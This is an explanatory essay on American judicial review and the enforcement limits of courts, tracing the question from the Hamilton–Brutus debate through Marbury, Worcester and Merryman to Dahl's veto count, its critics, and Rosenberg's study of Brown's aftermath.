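# Courts as a check without purse or sword

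## The claim of 1788 and its first tests

Judicial review is a court's power to declare a law or official act invalid because it conflicts with the constitution or other higher law. American courts have used it for more than two centuries against presidents, Congress and the states. They mostly lack enforcement power, the ability to put a ruling into effect with their own force or money. When a judge rules that the government has broken the law, someone else has to release the prisoner or stop collecting the tax, and that person often works for the government that lost the case.

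Before they had a Supreme Court, Americans were arguing about whether a court without purse or sword could restrain anyone. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 proposed a Constitution with a separate national judiciary. State conventions had to ratify it, and in New York its supporters and opponents debated it in print.

### Hamilton and Brutus

Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 78* (1788), published under the name "Publius" and still widely quoted, distinguishes the branches of government by what each controls. The executive "holds the sword of the community". The legislature controls the purse and makes the rules. The judiciary controls neither sword nor purse, has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and needs the executive's help even to make its judgments effective. Hamilton concluded that the judiciary would always be the least dangerous branch. It could never successfully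 attack the other two and needed protection from them, so he argued that judges should keep their posts during good behaviour, in practice usually for life.

Hamilton then gave these weak courts the task of judging whether statutes violate the constitution. Legislators, he reasoned, hold delegated authority, and a delegate who acts against the terms of his commission acts without authority. The constitution is the people's commission to the legislature, so a statute that contradicts it is void. When both bear on a case, courts must compare them, because interpreting laws is their job. Judges already choose between conflicting statutes of equal authority by applying the later one. When one law comes from a higher authority, they should apply that one, regardless of date. Hamilton denied that this put judges above legislators, arguing that it put the people above both.

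If courts without force are too weak to endanger liberty, they may also be too weak to protect it. Hamilton's partial answer was that legislators who expect the courts to resist an unjust bill will moderate it before they pass it. If he was right, much of the check works on laws that never reach a courtroom, and those are hard to count. He also admitted that judges would need "an uncommon portion of fortitude" to resist a constitutional violation that most of the community wanted.

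An opponent writing as "Brutus" had already argued that the proposed court would be dangerously powerful. The teaching site that reprints *Brutus XV* identifies him as most likely Robert Yates of New York. "From this court there is no appeal", he warned in *Brutus XI* in January 1788. Two months later, *Brutus XV* compared the court with England's. English judges also held office during good behaviour, and he thought that sensible, since a king who could dismiss judges and stop their pay could get the verdicts he wanted. But the House of Lords could correct English judges' errors, and Parliament could pass a new law to explain an old one. The Americans had adopted judicial independence without these means of correction. Congress could not overrule the Court's reading of the Constitution by statute or cut a judge's salary, and it could remove a judge only for crimes, not for mistaken rulings.

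Brutus also argued that such a court would extend its power by deciding disputes between private people, which the public was not watching. Each decision would become a precedent for the next, and a series of them would be in place before most citizens had heard of it. He preferred to leave the meaning of the Constitution to elected legislators, because voters could vote them out of office.

In *The Federalist 81* (1788), Hamilton called the danger of judicial usurpation "a phantom". Judges, he wrote, had a "total incapacity to support [their] usurpations by force", and Congress could impeach any who tried. He conceded that a legislature cannot reverse a judgment in a decided case and can only change the rule for later ones. In the same essay, he used the courts' lack of force to argue that letting individuals sue a state for its debts would be pointless, because nobody could collect the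 money without going to war with the state.

Brutus and Hamilton were less opposed than they sound, because a court can have the last word, as Brutus argued, and still lack the means to make anyone act on it, as Hamilton argued. Brutus came closer than Hamilton to explaining why the last word might matter anyway. In his twelfth essay, which the Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison* (2020) reprints, he predicted that legislators would "not readily pass laws which they know the courts will not execute". A government that wants to jail people under a statute generally needs a judge to convict them, so judges can stop a policy that depends on the courts by declining to take part. They cannot stop a policy this way if soldiers or land surveyors carry it out.

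### What a court has to borrow

American federal courts have marshals to carry out their orders. Congress created the marshals in 1789, in the same act that set up the court system, and gave them four-year terms but let the president remove them at any time (U.S. Marshals Service, *United States Marshals and Their Deputies*). Today they belong to the executive branch. Many people infer from this that judges are helpless against a president who refuses to obey, but the law professor David Noll disagrees in the podcast *David Noll on Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* (Rozenshtein, Noll and Patja, 2025).

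Congress may not reduce a sitting judge's salary, but it sets the rest of the courts' budget. The president picks the judges and the Senate confirms them. Congress also controls much of the courts' jurisdiction, meaning the kinds of case they may hear. It decides whether lower federal courts exist, and the Supreme Court hears appeals only "with such exceptions, and under such regulations as the congress shall make". Congress can even change when the Supreme Court sits. It did so while Marbury's suit, described below, was pending, and the justices could not sit again until February 1803.

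Above all, a court needs officials willing to carry out its orders, whether they are prison wardens, state judges, governors or generals. A judge can hold a disobedient official in contempt, which can carry fines or jail, but someone has to make the arrest. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", but whether this obliges him to enforce a judgment is still debated, according to *Executive Enforcement of Judicial Orders*, a historical essay from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

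### Marbury, Worcester, Merryman

*Marbury v. Madison* began with an undelivered commission. On 2 March 1801, with a day or so left in office, President John Adams nominated William Marbury as a justice of the peace in the District of Columbia. The Senate approved, Adams signed the commission, and his secretary of state, John Marshall, sealed it. Marshall's brother was supposed to deliver it, but he had too many commissions to carry and brought it back. The new president, Thomas Jefferson, was Adams's political enemy and forbade anyone to hand it over. Marbury asked the Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order commanding an official to do his duty, against Jefferson's secretary of state, James Madison. John Marshall was by then Chief Justice and had to decide the case.

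Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* explains that Marshall was in a bad position. If he ordered Madison to deliver the commission, the administration would ignore him, and everyone would see that the Court could be ignored. If he turned Marbury away, he would look beaten, and Madison had not even bothered to appear. Marshall held that Marbury had a right to his commission and that the law gave him a remedy, but that he had come to the wrong court. A 1789 act of Congress let the Supreme Court issue such orders. However, the Constitution lists the few kinds of suit that may start in the Supreme Court rather than reach it on appeal, and Marbury's was not one of them. Congress could not add to the list, so that part of the act was void.

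The Court had struck down part of a federal law for the first time, but only the Court had to change its conduct, by giving up a power that Congress had offered it. Jefferson's administration kept the commission.

*Marbury v. Madison* is thin evidence that judges can restrain a government. Twenty years later, Jefferson was still complaining that Marshall should have stopped once he found that he had no jurisdiction. The historian Jack Rakove, whom the Federal Judicial Center excerpts at length, thinks that the decision had "little palpable import" and touched only the least controversial subject, the judiciary's own duties. Judicial review also predated Marshall's decision. Several state courts had already used it, and the Supreme Court had reviewed and upheld a federal tax in 1796, as the National Constitution Center's *Marbury v. Madison and the Independent Supreme Court* points out. Marshall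 asserted the power in a case where nobody could disobey him. More than fifty years passed before the Court struck down another federal statute.

The ruling in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) did require other people to act. Georgia had made it a crime for non-Cherokees to live on Cherokee land without a state licence. Samuel Worcester and other missionaries refused to apply for one, and a Georgia court sentenced them to four years' hard labour. Worcester then turned down a pardon so that his case could go to the Supreme Court, according to Teaching American History's *Worcester v. Georgia*. Marshall held that the Cherokee were an independent political community in which Georgia's laws had no force, and the Court ordered the Georgia court to reverse the conviction. The Georgia court refused, the governor promised defiance, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing.

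Jackson probably never made the remark often attributed to him, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it." The line seems to have first appeared in 1864, in a book by the newspaper publisher Horace Greeley, who gave a former congressman as his source. Jackson did express much the same view in April 1832, when he wrote to a friend that the decision was "still born" and that the Court could not "coerce Georgia to yield to its mandate". But he was not disobeying an order, because the Court had not given him one. DocsTeach's *Worcester v. Georgia* reproduces the papers in the case file, which went to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia.

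A political settlement freed the missionaries. Late in 1832 South Carolina challenged federal authority over the tariff, and Jackson's administration pressed Georgia to settle in order to isolate South Carolina. Georgia repealed the licensing law in December and pardoned Worcester in January 1833. The state kept seizing Cherokee land and giving it to others, and the forced march west known as the Trail of Tears followed in 1838.

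*Ex parte Merryman* (1861) was a conflict between a judge and the army. In the first weeks of the Civil War, after mobs in Maryland attacked Union troops on their way to defend Washington, President Abraham Lincoln authorised his commanders to suspend habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge makes a jailer produce a prisoner and justify holding him. At two in the morning on 25 May, soldiers took John Merryman from his house on suspicion of helping to wreck railway bridges and locked him in Fort McHenry in Baltimore. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the commanding general, George Cadwalader, to bring Merryman to court on 27 May.

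According to the circuit court's record of *Ex parte Merryman*, a colonel arrived at eleven o'clock without the prisoner. He brought a courteous letter in which General Cadwalader cited the president's authority and asked for time to get instructions. Taney ordered the marshal to bring Cadwalader in for contempt. The next morning the marshal sent in his card at the fort's outer gate, was told there was no answer, and left. Taney excused him. A marshal could call on citizens to help make an arrest, but Taney thought the army was obviously stronger than any force the marshal could raise. He wrote an opinion holding that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus and acknowledging that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome". He had the clerk send Lincoln a copy.

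Lawyers and historians have often retold the Merryman case as the time Lincoln defied the Supreme Court's order to free a prisoner. Tillman (2015), in *Ex Parte Merryman*, disputes that version. Taney wrote that Merryman was entitled to his freedom, but his final order only directed a clerk to send some papers and did not require anyone to release him. Tillman (2023) complains that he has explained this "again and again and again". Emerging Civil War's *Ex parte Merryman Revisited* (2026) adds that Lincoln was never a party to the case, and attributes the legend to Taney's own embellishments. These corrections are sound but leave much of the story intact. A general did not comply with Taney's order to produce Merryman, and Taney had no way to make him. Despite Taney's opinion, Merryman remained in military custody until that July, when a civilian court indicted him for treason and released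 him on bail, and he never stood trial.

### Three questions and three kinds of response

People who argue about the power of courts tend to confuse three questions: whether the court ever rules against those in power, whether those in power obey, and whether their obedience changes what happens.

A good record on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Judges who share the government's opinions may never order anything unwelcome, in which case everyone will obey them. The political scientist Robert Dahl pursued this suspicion in 1957 by counting how often the Supreme Court had blocked a national majority. Marshall's manoeuvre in *Marbury* shows that a judge who foresees a refusal can also avoid giving the order, which leaves no disobedience in the record. The Federal Judicial Center treats *Worcester* and *Merryman* as rare exceptions and holds that Americans have respected judicial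 decisions in nearly all cases. That is probably right about the rulings judges issued, but it doesn't account for those they decided not to issue.

In *Worcester*, the Court passed one test by ruling squarely against Georgia but failed the next when Georgia would not obey. Even if Georgia had obeyed, Marshall's order covered only the convictions of Worcester and a fellow missionary, Elizur Butler, who would have left prison some months sooner. His reasoning also condemned the land seizures, but to stop them the Cherokee would have needed further orders and officials prepared to enforce them against the state.

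Responses to a ruling can be divided into compliance, evasion and open defiance. Compliance is doing what the ruling requires. Evasion is appearing to accept the ruling while keeping the forbidden policy through delay, partial execution or a new legal form. Open defiance is publicly refusing to obey the ruling or knowingly acting against it. The Georgia court's refusal was open defiance. It would have been evasion if Georgia had reversed the convictions, passed a reworded licensing law and arrested the missionaries again. Cadwalader's response is harder to classify. He asked for a postponement, which resembles evasion, but he knew what the writ required and told the judge why he was not doing it, which is closer to defiance.

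An official can publicly call a judgment absurd and still comply fully with the court's order. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court declared that Black people could not be citizens. Lincoln's administration later issued them passports, which only citizens could hold. An interview excerpted on the history site Bunk describes this as a rejection of the Court's reasoning, not of its order. The same is true of Jackson's contempt for *Worcester*.

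Evasion is the hardest of the three responses to detect, because evasive officials have every reason to look obedient. Open defiance tends to get noticed, as when the *New York Times* wrote about Taney and Cadwalader on 29 May 1861, the day after the marshal returned from the fort alone.

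## Dahl's count of Supreme Court vetoes, 1957, and the later recounts

In 1957 Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, counted how often the Supreme Court had blocked the people governing the United States. The Court's admirers and critics both tended to assume that it protected minorities against majorities, and argued about whether it should. In *Decision-Making in a Democracy*, Dahl asked whether it had ever done so with much success.

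### A stand-in for the majority

Dahl pointed out that justices often decide cases that the law does not settle. The constitutional text is vague, precedents support both sides, and experts disagree about the consequences of either ruling. Justices who choose in such a case are making policy, so it is fair to ask who gains. They duplicate the legislature's work if they give majorities what they want, but are hard to reconcile with democracy if they regularly favour minorities at a majority's expense. Dahl doubted that the Court regularly favoured minorities in this way, so he thought scholars' extensive efforts to reconcile the practice with democracy were largely beside the point.

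Dahl needed to know what national majorities had wanted, and for most of the Court's history nobody knows. Scientific polling was recent. Only about 40 to 60 per cent of adults voted in national elections, and a vote for a candidate reveals little about the voter's opinion of a particular law. He therefore used a stand-in that he called the lawmaking majority, meaning a majority of those voting in the House and Senate, together with the president. Each federal law that the Court struck down had once had such a majority behind it. The few polls available suggested that the views of Congress did not differ much from those of the members of the public who had an opinion. Dahl treated the lawmaking majority as the national one on these "somewhat uncertain grounds".

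This choice confined him to federal laws, because a state statute has no national majority behind it. He also left out the many cases in which the Court changes what a federal statute does by interpreting it, without declaring any of it void.

Dahl had a reason to expect few clashes even before counting them. Over the Court's history, a new justice had arrived every 22 months on average. A president could expect to make about two appointments in one term, and after two terms he had almost certainly shifted the Court's balance. Presidents rarely pick people hostile to their own policies, and senators rarely confirm people hostile to theirs. The views dominant on the Court were therefore "never for long out of line" with those of the lawmaking majority. He predicted that the Court would lose to a determined majority on a major policy and win mainly against weak majorities, such as one that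 had already broken up or one that cared little about the law in question.

### What the count showed

In 167 years the Court had struck down 86 provisions of federal law in 78 cases, or roughly one case every two years. In about half the cases the law was more than four years old, and in a tenth of them it was more than twenty years old. Justices who strike down a law after the lawmakers who passed it have lost power are not obstructing a current majority.

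Dahl therefore concentrated on the 38 cases that the Court decided within four years of enactment, when the coalition behind the law might still have been in office. The cut-off is crude, because a coalition can collapse sooner than that or defend an old law for decades. But it excludes the cases that reveal least about whether the Court can stand up to a government.

Dahl then sorted the 38 cases by how much each law had mattered to the lawmakers who passed it, though he admitted that some of the sorting was arbitrary. He also looked up what Congress did next.

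| What Congress did after the ruling | Major policy | Minor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the policy result | 17 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 12 |
| Changed its own policy, or unclear | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 15 |

Congress and the president eventually got the result they wanted in 17 of the 23 cases where the Court vetoed major policy. Excluding cases on the New Deal, the reform programme that President Franklin Roosevelt began in 1933, the figure was 10 of 15. Of the five cases where they failed, two concerned laws punishing supporters of the Confederacy, and the Radical Republican majority behind those laws was already breaking up. Two more concerned price controls under an act that ended three days after the decision. The fifth exempted stock dividends from income tax. On minor policy, Congress left 12 of 15 rulings alone, so most of the vetoes that lasted were ones nobody had tried to undo.

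In this table, a ruling counts as reversed if the government got its policy in the end, however long that took and even if the Court's reading of the Constitution survived. Outside the New Deal, Congress overcame four of the ten rulings in less than a year. The other six took a long struggle and came from only three disputes. One was over compensation for injured longshoremen and harbour workers. The Court struck down laws in 1920 and 1924 and upheld a third version in 1932. Another was over the income tax, which the Court rejected in 1895 and a constitutional amendment authorised in 1913. The third was over child labour. Dahl's notes name only nine cases for the ten reversals, so he seems to have counted the income tax case twice, presumably because the Court reheard it. The 17 reversals therefore came from fewer than 17 separate disputes. The exact percentages deserve little weight, though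 a few corrections would not change the general direction.

### Twenty-five years over child labour

Dahl considered the child labour cases the Court's most effective battle against legislators. In 1916 Congress used its power over interstate commerce to outlaw child labour, as part of President Woodrow Wilson's reform programme. Two years later the Court struck the law down by five votes to four. One of the five was James McReynolds, whom Wilson had appointed. Wilson made only three appointments to the Court in eight years, and Dahl thought he had wasted this one. Dahl wrote that if McReynolds had voted the other way, the rest of the struggle "need not have occurred".

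Congress at once tried to evade the ruling by pursuing the same policy in a new legal form, a tax on employers who used child labour. The Court struck that down too, in 1922. In 1924 Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment. Several state legislatures ratified it quickly, but others resisted and it stalled. Congress did not pass a new law until 1938, under Roosevelt, and the Court upheld it in 1941.

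Nobody openly defied the Court during this period. A federal ban does little unless judges enforce it against employers, so the justices could stop the policy by refusing to enforce it, much as Brutus had foreseen. Dahl counted the episode as a defeat for the Court because Congress eventually got its way, but this understates the veto's effect, since a ten-year-old mill worker of 1916 was thirty-five when the Court gave in. However, the amendment also failed in the state legislatures, so the national majority against child labour may have been weaker than the votes in Congress implied.

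### The New Deal exception

Twelve of the 38 cases concerned New Deal laws, and in eleven of them the Court ruled within two years of enactment. Dahl attributed this mostly to bad luck. Roosevelt waited four years for his first vacancy, and the odds against such a wait were about four to one. Dahl also argued that the rulings did less damage than they appeared to. Four of the twelve cases were trivial or minor. A fifth ended the system of industry-written codes of fair competition three weeks before it was due to expire, and Roosevelt was by then relieved to lose it. In the remaining seven, the government reached its goals within a few years.

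Early in 1937, after a landslide re-election, Roosevelt asked Congress for the power to add up to six justices. His "court-packing" plan failed, but the Court changed course anyway. That March, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld a state minimum wage law and overruled a 1923 decision. It soon began upholding New Deal laws as well. By the end of his second term, Roosevelt had appointed five justices.

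The timing is a problem for Dahl's account because the change began before Roosevelt had appointed anyone, so new appointments cannot have started it. The justices had also already reached their decision in *Parrish* when Roosevelt announced his court-packing plan, though many people have assumed that the plan frightened them, according to the Virginia Quarterly Review's discussion of the legal historian G. Edward White. White calls the theory that the election and the plan caused the change "discredited", and points to innovative rulings from 1934. The Wilson Quarterly's *Supreme Shifts* describes a continuing argument among historians over whether the change was a sudden surrender or a gradual evolution. The plan could still have encouraged the justices to stay on their new course.

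### A member of the governing alliance

Dahl concluded that the Court is normally part of the alliance that governs the country. He saw American politics as a series of long-lived coalitions, such as the Jacksonians, the Republicans after the Civil War and the New Deal Democrats. The Court, he argued, supports the ruling coalition's main policies except in the short transitions between coalitions. By itself, he wrote, it is "almost powerless to affect the course of national policy". He compared it to a powerful committee chairman in Congress, who cannot kill what the rest of the leadership has agreed on but can often decide the timing and the details.

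Dahl thought the Court's main task was to confer legitimacy. When the justices uphold a policy, its opponents find it harder to call it unlawful. He also thought the Court was most effective when it set limits for officials, agencies and state governments, because national leaders may then support it, as President Jackson had not in *Worcester*. Similarly, he argued that enough political leaders agreed with the 1954 school desegregation ruling to protect the Court. His tables do not test these claims, because they contain no state cases and no evidence of what people think about a law after the Court upholds it.

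Dahl judged the Court's record on rights harshly. Up to 1957 it had never struck down a federal law under the First Amendment, which protects speech, religion, the press and assembly. He found fewer than ten cases in which it had defended basic liberties under the Fourth to Seventh Amendments, and he thought these had made very little difference. He also found about fifteen in which the justices had used constitutional rights to protect a privileged group, such as slaveholders against slaves or property owners against wage earners. On this record, a Court with more power over majorities would not necessarily have used it to protect the weak.

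### What the count leaves out

Casper (1976), in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making*, argued, partly from newer evidence, that the Court had more influence than Dahl allowed. From 1958 to 1974 the Court struck down federal legislation in 28 cases, about three and a half times the earlier yearly rate. Several of the laws had stripped people of their citizenship or restricted members of the Communist Party. The First Amendment record also changed when the justices, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), struck down a three-year-old law that made people ask in writing before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. Congress could still win when it cared enough. In December 1970 the Court held that Congress could not lower the voting age to 18 for state elections, and by July 1971 the states had ratified an amendment that did.

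Casper also restored the kinds of cases that Dahl had excluded. Justices can change federal policy just by reading a statute broadly, and Casper cites two rulings on the military draft. Congress had exempted people whose religious beliefs forbade them to fight. In 1965 and 1970 the Court read the exemption to cover men with no conventional belief in God. These rulings changed who had to fight in Vietnam, but a count of vetoes omits them. Congress could have undone them with an ordinary law.

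In state cases, the same justices in effect made national policy when they forced states to redraw electoral districts, ended official prayers in public schools and set new rules for the police. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, the Court has struck down an average of 18 federal laws and 122 state and local laws per decade. Levinson (2020), in *Mastering the Cases and Delineating the Role of the Supreme Court*, recalls Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion that the country would survive if the Court lost its power to void acts of Congress, but that the Union would be in danger if it could not void state laws. This all agrees with Dahl's remark that the Court is strongest against lower governments, and it means that his tables measure the Court's power where it is weakest.

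Even the federal vetoes are hard to count. The Court long kept no list of them and did not label them in its decisions. Keith Whittington (2019), in *Identifying Cases of Judicial Review*, recalls that when scholars first debated the subject seriously, their totals ranged from zero to dozens. Emenaker, in *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides*, counts 167 acts of Congress nullified between 1791 and 2010, nearly 60 per cent of them since 1960. Whittington read every case he could find up to the spring of 2018, 1,308 in all. As Levinson reports, the Court upheld the law in 963 of them and invalidated or limited it in 345. The figure of 345 is far above Dahl's 78 partly because it covers another six decades and partly because it includes cases in which the justices narrowed a law to avoid a constitutional conflict.

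Whittington's recount weakens one part of Dahl's theory. If the Court mostly removes laws passed by majorities that have since lost power, it should strike down old laws more readily than new ones. Lindquist (2023), reviewing Whittington's book *Repugnant Laws*, reports that Whittington found no clear evidence of this, though he did find that the Court had worked within dominant coalitions more often than against them. In *A Political History of Judicial Review* (Balkinization, 2019), Whittington writes that Dahl was "on to something important", but that elected leaders often welcome the Court's intervention. Coalitions are also less united than a vote suggests. Some members support a bill out of loyalty or in exchange for a favour, and do not mind losing it later. Striking down a recent law can therefore help the government, or at least do it little harm.

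### Appointments or caution

If the Court seldom opposes the government, the justices may agree with it or be afraid of it. Dahl argued that they agree with it because of appointments. Funston (1975), in *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections*, went further and argued that the Court hardly tries to resist except during a realignment. Gates (1984), in *The American Supreme Court and Electoral Realignment*, describes realignments as periods when the political agenda changes fast and party support shifts for a long time. The elections that produce them are called critical elections.

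For the years 1801 to 1969, Funston compared four critical periods with the calmer years between them. In the critical periods, the Court struck down federal laws of any age about 1.2 times as often per year as in the calmer ones. For laws less than four years old, the ratio was 3.1.

Canon and Ulmer (1976), in a reply also titled *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections*, noticed that Funston's eight-year periods each contained nine years because he had included both election years. Correcting this lowered his ratios to 1.05 and 2.60. They also found that one law he counted as recent was five years old, and Dahl's list of 38 contains the same mistake. Funston admitted that most of the cases in his critical periods fell between 1928 and 1936, so the evidence for a theory about realignments in general comes largely from the New Deal.

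*The Supreme Court and Political Eras* (1992) reported a more damaging finding, that the picture of holdover justices resisting a new coalition fit only the New Deal. More often, the ruling coalition had already remade the Court, which then struck down laws the coalition had passed. Friendly appointments evidently do not prevent vetoes, although they may keep the Court from striking down the policies that matter most to the government.

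Epstein, Knight and Martin (2001), in *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker*, accepted Dahl's conclusion but not his main reason for it. Dahl assumed that justices vote for what they sincerely prefer. Epstein, Knight and Martin argued that justices who want their rulings to last adapt their decisions to the response they expect from Congress and the president. Appointments still matter on this account, but a hostile Court could behave like a friendly one. The two explanations make different predictions. If justices are cautious, they should strike down fewer laws when they are further from Congress in ideology.

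In *The Supreme Court, Congress, and Judicial Review* (2005), Segal and Westerland tested this prediction. They placed the Court's median justice and both chambers of Congress on a common ideological scale and counted the federal laws that the Court struck down each year from 1949 to 2001. The Court's ideological distance from Congress had no detectable effect on this number, but the Court struck down more laws as it became more conservative.

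A yearly total, however, does not distinguish a law that Congress would defend from one it has forgotten. Hall and Ura (2015), in *Judicial Majoritarianism*, instead followed 260 important statutes from 1949 to 2008, chosen because the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had mentioned them in their end-of-session stories on Congress. They used the relationship between legislators' ideology and their original votes on each law to estimate how likely the lawmakers in office in each later year were to support it. They then took the estimate for the pivotal lawmaker, the least willing person whose support the law would need to pass. This is a large improvement on Dahl's four-year cut-off because it estimates whether a majority for the law still exists.

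The Court heard 122 challenges to these laws and struck down all or part of a law 51 times. A law with high current support had about a 1.7 per cent chance of being struck down in the year after its enactment, against 3.5 per cent for a law with low support. Dahl's pattern is therefore real, but it unexpectedly arises when the justices choose which challenges to hear. Support in Congress affected that choice but had no measurable effect on how they ruled. The justices receive more than 8,000 petitions a year and accept fewer than 100, by secret vote and without having to give reasons, so they can easily avoid a conflict with Congress by declining a case.

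Hall and Ura also found that the pattern appeared only when the Court was ideologically distant from Congress, whether or not the justices and lawmakers agreed about the law in question. This favours caution over agreement as the explanation, but it is not conclusive. Cases may also be missing because people who expected to lose, or expected the Court to turn them away, never sued. Epstein, Segal and Victor had already argued in *Dynamic Agenda-Setting on the United States Supreme Court* (2002) that justices consider the other branches when they choose cases, but they found a different effect. According to Hall and Ura, their study found that a Court far from Congress took a larger share of constitutional cases, where Congress cannot overturn the result with an ordinary law.

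### Slower appointments

The turnover that Dahl's argument relied on has slowed since he wrote. From Charles Whittaker's arrival in March 1957 to John Paul Stevens's in December 1975, a new justice joined the Court every 22 or 23 months on average, almost exactly the old rate. From Stevens to Ketanji Brown Jackson in June 2022, the average was 37 months. No justice joined between August 1994 and September 2005, a gap nearly as long as the twelve-year record in Dahl's table. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in a full term, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first.

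At the old pace, it took about nine years to replace five justices, a majority of the Court. At the newer pace, it takes more than fifteen. The presidency changed party five times between 2001 and 2025. A coalition can now win an election, govern and lose office while most of the justices are its opponents' appointees.

Baumgardner and TerBeek (2022), in *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court*, call Dahl's views "no longer defensible" and urge political scientists to move beyond his article. They cite research on insecure congressional majorities, Congress's declining capacity and the organised conservative legal movement. These developments undermine Dahl's account, which depends on the Court belonging to a stable alliance. If control of Congress keeps changing, justices can outlast several majorities, and a weak Congress will have trouble reversing their rulings.

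The number of vetoes has not risen to match. Lindquist reports Whittington's finding that, up to 2018, the Court under Chief Justice John Roberts was far less active against federal laws than its predecessors. Yet *Why Does the Supreme Court Uphold So Many Laws* finds that only under Roberts have the justices begun to behave as theorists expect of a "veto player", someone whose main power is to say no. Both findings can be true if the Court hears few challenges but more often takes them in order to strike down a law. It may also be that Dahl described his own century fairly well but his explanation no longer holds.

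### Why few vetoes prove little

A timid court and a formidable one can strike down the same number of laws. Suppose legislators want to pass twenty laws that the justices would consider unconstitutional. They might pass all twenty and lose only two because the justices are afraid to hear the other eighteen challenges. Or they might expect the court to strike the laws down, so they drop eighteen in advance, pass two and lose both. The court would also strike down two laws if the justices and legislators agreed about nearly everything and only two such laws ever came up.

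Hall and Ura's results are evidence that the justices were cautious. Hamilton had predicted in 1788 that legislators would be cautious too, but this is harder to detect because a bill that nobody introduces has no roll-call vote to analyse. Casper thought it plausible that members of Congress consider likely rulings when they decide what to pass, but he set the problem aside. Dahl could not address it with his method because he started from laws that Congress had enacted.

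Dahl's own cases show signs that the Court's rulings deterred Congress from passing similar laws. After the Court rejected the income tax in 1895, the tax's supporters eventually turned to a constitutional amendment, which is much harder to pass than a statute. Congress also turned to an amendment after the second child labour ruling in 1922, and it passed no new general ban until 1938. Dahl's count includes no child labour vetoes for those sixteen years because the Court had no such law to strike down.

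## Whether court victories change anything: from Brown in 1954 to Rosenberg and his critics

Dahl counted the cases in which the Supreme Court stopped Congress from doing something. Judges have a harder time making officials start doing something, because the officials can defeat the ruling by doing nothing. The most famous American example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Court held that states could not run separate public schools for Black and white children. Many lawyers regard *Brown* as proof that judges can transform a country, but the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that the courts had contributed very little to the transformation.

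### The dynamic court and the constrained court

Rosenberg contrasted two views of courts. In the dynamic view, courts can be powerful agents of reform, sometimes more effective than legislatures. Judges do not face elections, so they can act against public opinion. Anyone can bring a case, with or without political connections. A ruling may also educate the public or push an issue onto the agenda in Congress.

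People who hold the constrained view expect courts to achieve major reform only rarely. Epstein (1991), in an early review of Rosenberg's book, lists three constraints. First, constitutional rights are limited, so many demands for reform have no legal basis. For example, Tushnet (2004) recounts in *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education* that lawyers for welfare recipients won many cases under federal statutes, but the Supreme Court never accepted that the Constitution guarantees public assistance. When Congress rewrote the statutes in 1996, the lawyers could do nothing. Second, judges lack independence from the other branches, which appoint them and control their budget. Third, judges lack the tools to design a policy and carry it out, which was Hamilton's point about the purse and the sword.

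Rosenberg took the constrained view but allowed exceptions. Courts can bring about reform when there is ample precedent for it, when many members of Congress and the executive support it, and when the public either supports it or does not much mind. All of this has to be true at once, along with at least one of the following:

- somebody outside the courts rewards people for complying;
- somebody outside the courts makes people pay for not complying;
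- private businesses can put the ruling into effect by selling a service;
- the officials who must carry out the ruling are willing to act, and can use it to demand money or to hide behind.

These conditions are demanding, and Rosenberg concluded that American courts "can almost never be effective producers of significant social reform". He defined significant social reform as nationwide change that extends basic goods, such as political rights or equal treatment, to large groups of people who had lacked them. In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to his critics, Rosenberg complains that people read him as denying that courts matter at all. He accepts that lawsuits over asbestos and unsafe cars changed what Americans could buy, and that judges can block reform by striking down statutes, as the Supreme Court did with child labour laws. He objects to reformers who go to court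 when the conditions are missing and spend money and effort there that they could have spent on politics.

### Ten years after Brown

The Court took another year to decide what should happen next. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose lawyers had brought the cases, would accept some delay if the Court set a deadline no later than September 1956. The Southern states wanted no deadline. *Tilting at Windmills* (Rosenberg, 2006) reprints part of the hearing, in which Chief Justice Earl Warren asked S. E. Rogers, a lawyer for South Carolina, whether there would be an honest attempt to conform to the decree. "Let us get the word 'honest' out of there", Rogers replied. He told Warren that whites would not send their children to Black schools. In May 1955, in a decision known as *Brown II*, the justices told district judges to desegregate "with all deliberate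 speed", without setting a deadline.

Southern officials mixed evasion with open defiance. By 1957 they had enacted at least 136 new segregation laws and constitutional amendments. Many areas evaded the decision through "pupil placement" systems, in which officials claimed to assign each child by ability or available space but actually assigned them by race. Virginia closed public schools and reopened them as segregated private academies. In Congress, 101 members signed a manifesto promising to use "all lawful means" to reverse the decision, and President Dwight Eisenhower never used his prestige to support it. Many state and local judges in the South believed in segregation themselves and let cases drag on. Two of the original lawsuits, which had begun in 1951 and 1952, were still before the courts in 1963.

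Judges also had to wait for somebody to sue. More than 2,200 Southern school districts had pupils of both races, and lawyers had to sue them one at a time. Black parents who sued risked harassment and violence. By 1964 the NAACP had helped bring only 30 cases, and just 7 per cent of Southern districts had a court-ordered plan, according to *From Brown to Busing* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2007).

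Ten years after the ruling, the Southern Education Reporting Service (1964), an organisation of newspaper editors, published a count of Black pupils who went to school with any whites. In the eleven states of the old Confederacy, 34,110 of 2.9 million Black pupils did so, or 1.18 per cent. More than half of them were in Texas. Alabama had 21, South Carolina 10 and Mississippi none. Even these figures overstate integration, because a single white pupil was enough to make a school count as mixed. The total for Arkansas fell from 1,084 to 366 because one white child left an otherwise all-Black school.

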